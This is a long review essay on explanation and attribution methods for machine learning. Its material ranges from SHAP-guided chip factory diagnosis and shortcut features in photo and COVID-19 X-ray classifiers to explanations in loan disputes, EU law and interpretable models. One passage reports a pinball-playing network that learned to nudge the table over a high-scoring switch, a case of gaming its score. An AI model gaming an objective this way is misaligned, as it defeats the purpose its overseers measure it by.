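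The company then used the procedure on a second product, where the procedure identified two etching processes. After engineers changed both, the loss of chips fell by 51.3%. This is the difference between February to June 2020 and the following two months, and there was no control group. The company had also chosen the product because its yield was low, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But the company's usual tools (correlation analysis and expert knowledge) had not identified either process, and the extended lasso found nothing.

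Senoner and colleagues used only SHAP, so their study can't show whether LIME would have produced the same shortlist. Disagreement may matter less here than in explaining a loan refusal, because the company needed to know which process to examine, not how much each of the 173 measurements of the etching process contributed. Like every method based on past records, the procedure also misses problems that have always been present. If an oven has always been too hot, the data contain no good batches to compare with, and temperature will appear irrelevant.

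Shapley values are the most widely used explanation method in semiconductor analytics, according to *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), but the paper argues that they suit the industry badly. They require combining measurements from routes through the factory that no wafer could take, and the usual baseline doesn't account for the fact that factories process wafers in lots. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) objects that Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and local linear models don't account for how far a measurement is from its normal value, which is what someone diagnosing a defect wants to know. These are good reasons to look for better methods, but the result at Hitachi ABB suggests that scores with such faults can still lead engineers to the right machine.

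Another chip maker got useful suggestions without attributions. Its engineers wanted a decision tree small enough to read. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes how the developers of an explanation toolkit used an accurate neural network to train a better tree. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The engineers began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This is the developers' own account of a before-and-after change, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment in Lenzburg. But it shows that a readable model is a serious alternative to attributions where it can be made accurate enough.

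### Spurious features in photos and X-rays

Heat maps have also helped researchers find spurious features that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photos. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. Both classifiers recognised horses well. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the other classifier, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner of some photos, where a tag named the picture's source.

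About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the older model became much less confident that the photo showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed this fault, because the test photos came from the same collection and had the same tags. Someone looking through all the horse photos might have noticed the tags, but would not have known that only one of the two models relied on them. The heat map led to both discoveries, and the cut-and-paste test confirmed them.

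The neural network also had a fault, which people missed when they inspected its heat maps. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photos. The padding in aeroplane photos was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this only after software had grouped heat maps with similar patterns. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

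Some faults can be found without heat maps. In the same study, a network that played a computer version of pinball scored extremely well, and its heat maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Anyone who watched it play for a few minutes could probably have seen this.

A medical case from 2020 shows how attributions can work alongside other checks. Several groups had reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way. Their COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the other images from one American hospital. Any difference between these sources, even one unrelated to the disease, therefore predicted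 the label.

DeGrave and colleagues found the first evidence of a problem without attributions, when they tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals and half of the predictive performance disappeared. They then used a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines to find out why. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

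The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the model's score for the COVID-19 image as much as swapping the letters did, and only four raised the score for the negative image as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score.

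DeGrave and colleagues show that a simpler method, averaging all the images from each source, is enough to make the differences in letters and edges visible. Average images can't show that a model relies on those differences, but the swaps can, once somebody has thought of what to swap. The researchers also had reason to be suspicious from the start, since they knew how the data had been put together.

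The heat maps did add information that tests at other hospitals could miss. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both sets of data, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on outside tests alone.

Heat maps are less suited to properties spread over the whole image. For these, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a check in which a separate model learns to recognise only one suspected property, such as sharpness, and is then tested on whether it can tell the COVID-19 images from the others. Such models could do so using sharpness and contrast on a popular public dataset, but not on three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Developers can run this check before they train a diagnostic model, and *A Pipeline for Automated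 Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends examining the data first, partly with classic statistics. However, the check only finds properties that someone has thought to look for.

### False discoveries in science

Spurious features are a particular problem for scientists because they can lead to false claims about nature. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* gives an example from drug discovery. Researchers trained neural networks to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein from their combined structure. The predictions were fairly accurate, and several studies concluded that the networks had learned how molecules and proteins interact.

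Control calculations and explanation methods later showed that the networks had largely memorised the molecules. Similar molecules often bind to the same protein with similar strength, so a network can predict well by recalling a similar molecule from its training data, without using the interaction. The attributions helped correct a mistake, but controls can often do this on their own, such as withholding the protein from the network to see whether its accuracy falls.

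Attributions would be more useful to scientists if they led to new discoveries. The factory experiment comes close, because it confirmed that a pattern in a model held for the machines, though this required an intervention on real wafers.

The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists spurious features in many other fields, including cybersecurity and finance. There are many faults that attributions could reveal, but the list doesn't show how often they do.

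### The searches that nobody publishes

Researchers publish the cases in which an attribution helped someone find a fault or improve a process. They have little reason to write about an engineer who spent a week on a highly ranked measurement that turned out to be irrelevant. Published cases can therefore show that attributions are sometimes useful, but not how often, or whether experienced staff would have done better by following their own guesses.

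Figures on ordinary use don't show how often attribution methods help. In 2023, Schwarzschild and colleagues reported more than 6 million downloads of the SHAP software in 30 days and more than 350,000 of LIME. Downloads can include automatic installations, and even a count of real users would not show whether they learned anything. Bhatt and colleagues found through interviews that developers are the main users, but did not measure how many of their searches succeeded. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend treating explanations as one signal among several in debugging, which seems sensible because little is known about how often they produce false leads.

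How high the success rate has to be depends on the costs. If checking a lead costs c and finding a real fault saves B, then following leads pays off when

share of leads that are right > c / B

If a test costs a factory €10,000 and a real fault costs it €1 million, attributions are worth following even if 98 out of 100 leads are false. Chip making is close to this, since *AI Explainability 360* estimates that a 1% increase in yield can be worth billions of dollars. The calculation is much less favourable where tests are expensive or faults are minor. It also leaves out the risk that a developer will see nothing alarming in the heat maps and stop looking for faults.

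### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. The factory is cooperative, since the engineers and everyone else there want an attribution to lead them to the truth. When a bank refuses a loan, the situation is adversarial. The applicant may want to use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to challenge.

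In a cooperative setting, disagreement between methods is an inconvenience, and may even provide extra leads. In an adversarial setting, it gives the bank a choice. Bordt and colleagues identify four things that the bank controls and that affect the explanation:

- **The method.** For one person in a dataset on incomes, SHAP gave a high score to the first of twelve features, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth.
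- **Its settings.** LIME's scores, for example, depend on how many altered copies it makes and which ones count as close.
- **The model.** On medical data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- **The comparison data.** In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

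The bank can take advantage of this without lying because, as the OR model showed, several conflicting attributions can each be a correct answer to a different question. That reassures a developer but makes matters worse for the applicant, because an outside examiner can't call the bank's choice an error. Providers can also deliberately manipulate explanations. Günther and colleagues cite several studies that demonstrate this, and one that found explanations hard to audit afterwards.

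A regulator could prescribe a method and a baseline in advance, so that the bank couldn't look at several explanations and pick the most convenient. Bordt and colleagues doubt that there is an objective basis for such a choice, but the rule could constrain the bank without identifying the one true explanation. The stronger objection is that the bank would still choose the model, and two equally accurate models can produce different explanations under the same rule.

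Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can check the explanations doesn't need them. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on cases they choose. They can then test directly whether, for instance, the model treats men and women differently. This argument is convincing for explanations that the bank supplies. But an examiner who faces a hundred features might still use an attribution method to decide what to test first, as a developer would. Bordt and colleagues allow for this when they write that the tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

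European law has become clearer since they wrote. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how.

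The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A SHAP chart covers part of this, since it shows which data the model used. But given the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, the company would have to rerun its model to say how different data would change the result. Under the rule on trade secrets, a court may also see more than the customer does, which could put the court in a position closer to that of the examiner Bordt and colleagues describe.

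### What it takes to overturn a decision

An accurate explanation of a decision may not help someone win a dispute over it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking *recourse*. When a bank refuses an application, an applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change before applying again, while one who contests it believes the bank was wrong and wants the decision reversed.

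Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 50%. It refuses one applicant, and her LIME explanation implies that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. Assume that a larger loan would actually make her less likely to repay, and that LIME describes the model well near her case. Then the model's estimate tends to rise with the size of the loan while the true probability falls, so the estimate must be wrong for some loans of about this size. The refusal could still be correct under the bank's rule, because the model may have put her probability of repaying at 20% when it was really 25%, and both are below 50%.

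Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the argument can go no further. Even proving that an error exists nearby requires LIME to fit well, with an average squared error smaller than the variance that the loan amount alone produces in its linear model. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the applicant gains very little from knowing that such an error exists. The table compares different kinds of evidence, from the weakest conclusion to the strongest.

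| What the applicant can establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME, plus a correct belief about a feature's direction |
| The decision is wrong for some similar case | A counterfactual, plus a correct belief that the two cases deserve the same decision |
| The decision is wrong given the applicant's data | Mistakes in the data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
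| The decision is wrong about the applicant | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |

The evidence in the last two rows doesn't depend on attributions. The simplest case is a mistake in the data. If the bank has recorded somebody else's unpaid debt, the applicant can prove it and ask the bank to run the model on the correct data. Facts that the model did not consider can be equally strong evidence. If a detector flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

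Conflicting predictions need more explanation. A bank could usually have trained many other models that fit its data equally well, and some of them might have approved the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the bank's model is in effect a random pick from this set, then

probability that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of the shares that approve and refuse

If 30 of 100 models approve an application and 70 refuse it, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because 70 models are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as grounds for reversing a decision, but most of the models in this example refuse the application. The disagreement seems a better reason for a person to review the case than for automatic approval.

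In the view of Freiesleben and colleagues, EU data protection law arguably already entitles people to such evidence, including the chance to submit further facts. Companies may object that training extra models is expensive and that letting applicants query a model could expose business secrets. The researchers reply that the right to contest a decision means little without this evidence, and that a company that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

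Two papers support the view that explanations of the model are too narrow for challenging a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that relying on existing technical explanations would limit the grounds on which people can challenge a decision. An attribution might still help an applicant decide which entry in a long credit record to check first, but she would need the record itself to prove that the entry was wrong.

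## What would count as a useful explanation

The engineers at the transistor factory needed to know which process to test, while a refused loan applicant needs grounds for reversing a decision. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other. Researchers have still proposed many general standards for explanations. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) catalogued such standards from 29 papers, including completeness, size and consistency between runs. They note that there is little evidence on how these properties relate to whether an explanation suits a real situation. They also describe a study by Liao and colleagues in which people's rankings of the properties depended on the task, in both lending and medicine.

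One way to test a standard is to ask whether an explanation could meet it without helping anyone, or fail it and still help. This table applies the test to seven standards. Verifiability means the explanation lets a person check the model's answer.

| Standard | Meets it but doesn't help | Fails it but helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other methods | Several methods give income a score of +0.2, but the applicant can't tell whether earning more would help | Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad maps look different, but both helped people predict the husky classifier |
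| Plausibility | A map highlights the tumour when the model used the time stamp | "Posting" makes no sense as evidence of atheism, so a developer notices the fault |
| Faithfulness | A chart correctly shows that an age of 70 raised a fraud score, but the analyst still can't tell whether there was fraud | Random highlights look odd only when the answer is wrong |
| Information about other cases | A list of all the weights in a large model is too long for anyone to use | A map of one circuit board shows an inspector where a component is missing |
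| Simulatability | A loan officer can predict refusals but can't tell which are mistakes | The same inspector finds the defect without being able to predict the AI |
| Better decisions | People learn to agree with a very accurate AI, then do worse at a site where it is often wrong | A developer finds a spurious feature without making any of the decisions |
| Verifiability | A quotation proves an answer that the person already knew | SHAP led engineers to a faulty machine, though only an experiment could confirm it |

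Attribution methods can still be useful, even though no single standard fits both of their uses. People who act on a claim about the model, such as auditors and refused applicants, need an explanation that is faithful enough for their purpose. People who act on the model's answer, such as doctors and inspectors, need help judging that answer. Helping the second group is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

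### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded.** The intended users do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses.
- **Human-grounded.** People, often without special training, do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
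- **Functionally grounded.** Nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation, such as the number of features it contains.

Formal measures cost the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Deletion scores don't meet this condition, since Colin and colleagues found that they did not predict how much a heat map helped people. Simulatability tests also need to be shown to predict how much a method helps in real work before anyone can use them to choose one for doctors.

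To find such links, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table could show what tasks have in common, such as how much time or expertise the user has. Filling it would be expensive because each cell requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend measuring how much explanations written by people help with the same task. If a colleague's explanation doesn't help a doctor, a better attribution method probably won't either.

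Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code. Explanations become necessary when mistakes matter and nobody can fully specify what the system must get right, for instance because nobody can list every way it might fail. A developer looking for unknown spurious features is in this position. A bank that wants to know whether its model approves men and women at the same rate can measure the rates without an explanation.

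### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. How the AI found the route doesn't matter, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They do not apply this argument to debugging or audits.

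A short calculation shows how valuable checking can be. Suppose that an AI is right in a share p of cases, that a person can always tell when it is right, and that the person otherwise solves the problem alone with accuracy h. Then

accuracy together = p + (1 − p) · h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time when working alone would still improve to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

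The same kind of explanation can be easy to check in one task and not in another. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may go on to call the film disappointing. Even in the maze, the reader can confirm that a route exists but not that none does, because a proposed route that crosses a wall doesn't rule out others.

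Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments, using the same strict criterion as Vaccaro and colleagues, that people and AI together had to outperform either alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed people to verify the answer met the criterion. Only three of the other 24 met it, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores achieved the same without explanations. None of the five explanations that allowed verification consisted of feature scores, while 20 of the other 24 did, at least in part.

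This pattern supports the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the experiments' results were public. Their criterion also excludes gains that leave people less accurate than the AI alone, so these results are compatible with the small average gain that Haag found.

Verification also requires knowledge of the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might want to know about a case: the true answer, what the model would answer, and whether the model is wrong. They show that, without assumptions about what people already know about the task, an explanation can improve only their knowledge of what the model would answer, because the explanation comes from the model. For example, if a heat map of a prostate scan highlights the wrong organ, only someone who knows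 where the prostate is can spot the mistake.

The argument assumes that the model contains no information that could improve its own prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, violates this assumption. Unless a real explanation reveals mistakes in a similar way, a person can use it to improve on the model's prediction only by combining it with their own knowledge.

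That knowledge can also mislead people. In experiments with a simulated AI, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with a prediction more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. This helps if their intuitions are good, but it also makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

### A question for every score

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to ordinary statistics. An average reduces a million incomes to one number, and SHAP reduces a model's behaviour to one number per feature. In the paper's terms, such a summary has an *interpretation* only if it captures an idea people already have and its relation to that idea is clear. A counterfactual has one because it shows what would need to change to get a different prediction.

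Attribution methods are supposed to capture the idea of an important feature. Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to show that a formal definition captures an informal idea. One is to show that independent attempts to define the idea produce equivalent definitions, as happened with "computable" in the 1930s. Attribution methods fail this test because they disagree. The other is to list the properties that any good definition must have and prove that only one definition has them all.

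Supporters of SHAP can make the second argument, because the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies a short list of conditions. But those conditions don't determine what replaces a missing feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider it an open question which such conditions people would endorse. A SHAP score therefore gives a feature's exact share of the credit, but few loan applicants would think to ask for that.

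People misread even statistics with a clear interpretation. Bordt and colleagues point to the p-value, which scientists often mistake for the probability that there is no effect. They conclude that attributions will mainly help experts, and that nobody should use them where a direct measure exists. For example, an attribution of zero for sex doesn't show that a model is fair, so an auditor should use a fairness measure instead.

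However, a method can be useful without a clear interpretation. The laypeople who saw Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves had no theory of what the colours meant, but they still predicted the classifier's output much better. They had no way to know when the maps would stop helping, as happened with the foxes. A stated question matters most when someone wants to rely on a method where nobody has tested it.

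### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends avoiding the problem by using models simple enough to understand directly. She argues that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

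The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is often insignificant for tables with meaningful features. COMPAS, the commercial tool that rates defendants, uses more than 130 factors, but it predicts new arrests no better than three rules based on age and past crimes. If each factor has a 1% chance of a typing error, independently of the others, then

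chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

A judge can check three rules by hand, and could also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but the judge may not know that.

This is a strong argument for lending and criminal justice. A refused applicant could read the actual reasons and work out what would change the result, without having to choose between SHAP and LIME. The claim that every explanation must be wrong is less convincing. A gradient exactly describes one property of a model, just as an average income can be exactly right without listing every income. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summary statistics" instead of explanations, which is close to the view of Bordt and colleagues.

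Readable models need testing too. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and cite attention weights, whose interpretability later research questioned. Fok and Weld add that people have not made significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with explanations added afterwards. For example, a judge could have a faithful account of a model and still not know whether a defendant will reoffend.

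Images and language are harder, because a readable model has to start from pixels or words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents an attempt by the company Guide Labs, which may have a product to sell. Its language model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of named concepts, so that the score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

score = Σ contribution of each concept + unexplained remainder

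Steerling-8B also learned from texts with masked words, so deletion tests suit it better than they suit most language models. On average, its benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so the label could mislead even if the sum is exact. Steerling-8B still produces attributions to words and concepts, so it is better seen as a model built to give those scores a definite meaning than as an alternative to attribution. Experiments with people are still needed to show whether the scores help anyone.

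### The case for abandoning explanations for users

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues against offering post-hoc explanations to users, including doctors and other specialists. It proposes that experts should test and certify an AI's outputs, and that the public should rely on those experts. The paper compares this to paracetamol, which patients take safely because clinical trials have shown that it works, although scientists do not fully understand how.

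They also claim that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. If a simpler model explains the original completely, the original was never a black box. If the explanation is incomplete, another model is needed to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. They reject the suggestion that experts could check the explanations, saying this would only give expert approval to misinformation.

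The proposal to test outputs is sound, but the regress doesn't follow, because an incomplete explanation can be tested by experiment instead of with another model. For example, the heat maps of the COVID-19 detectors did not have to be complete to give DeGrave and colleagues the idea of swapping the letters on the X-rays.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate even when they were given explanations. But the clinicians' accuracy fell slightly further without explanations, so the trial shows that the explanations gave little protection, not that they caused the harm.

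A model can pass certification for the wrong reason if the test cases share the spurious features it relies on, as the tagged horse photos did. Certifying that a model is usually right also doesn't explain why it refused a particular applicant. Afroogh and colleagues partly accept the first point, since they would keep attribution tools for developers. They also acknowledge that relying on experts could slow the use of AI and give powerful interests control over certification.

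### The case for narrow use and full reporting

Sarpong and Commey would keep attributions but require researchers to report the assumptions behind them. Their ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, covers the following:

- the model and the exact output
- what counts as a feature
- the baseline
- how the method treats missing features
- the path or sampling scheme
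- the mathematical properties that hold
- the approximation error
- a sanity check
- measures of faithfulness and stability
- known weaknesses in this setting

One example is a credit model with 14 features, explained using TreeSHAP with a baseline of 1,000 applicants. The report includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so SHAP may understate their joint effect.

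Sarpong and Commey also give a procedure for investigating disagreement. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compares their baselines and treatment of missing features, and measures sampling error. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of these match. This would prevent many false alarms, such as those caused by treating a gradient and a SHAP score as rival estimates of one quantity.

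The checklist makes an attribution reproducible, but an attribution could satisfy all ten items without helping anyone. The checklist doesn't require identifying the user, stating the user's question in plain words or testing the attribution with people. The credit example doesn't specify whether the chart is for a developer, a loan officer or the applicant, and each would need something different from it.

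### A specification for an X-ray model

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from four hospitals, and wants to know whether attribution maps would help it find faults before release.

- **User.** The users are developers who review the network. They can edit an image and run the network again, and they have one hour per network.
- **Question.** Which areas outside the lungs affect the pneumonia score of this X-ray, compared with X-rays of healthy people from all four hospitals? Properties of the whole image, such as sharpness, need a separate check.
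- **Method and baseline.** The company uses Integrated Gradients on the raw score, averaged over 200 healthy X-rays, 50 from each hospital. It adds up the sizes of the pixel scores within each square of a coarse grid, because developers can't do much with single pixels. The mix of hospitals is important, because a stamp that looked the same in every baseline image as in the X-ray would score zero.
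- **Rehearsal on a known flaw.** The company trains some networks to rely on a planted mark, such as a stamp, a faint letter or a thin border, and others without one. It confirms the difference by adding the marks to new images and checking whether the predictions change. The reviewers do not know which networks have a flaw or what marks to expect.
- **AI-only control.** The company randomly divides 84 developers into two equal groups. Everyone reviews one flawed and one normal network, with the same X-rays, predictions, editing tools and time, but only one group sees the maps. A reviewer succeeds by naming the planted mark and confirming its effect with an edited image.
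- **Failure.** The company expects about 40% of the control group to find the flaw and hopes that the maps will raise this to 70%. With 42 people per group, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting such a gain. A gain of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the company decides in advance to count it as a failure. It will also reject the maps if the people who see them approve more of the flawed networks than the control group does, because the maps would then be giving false reassurance.
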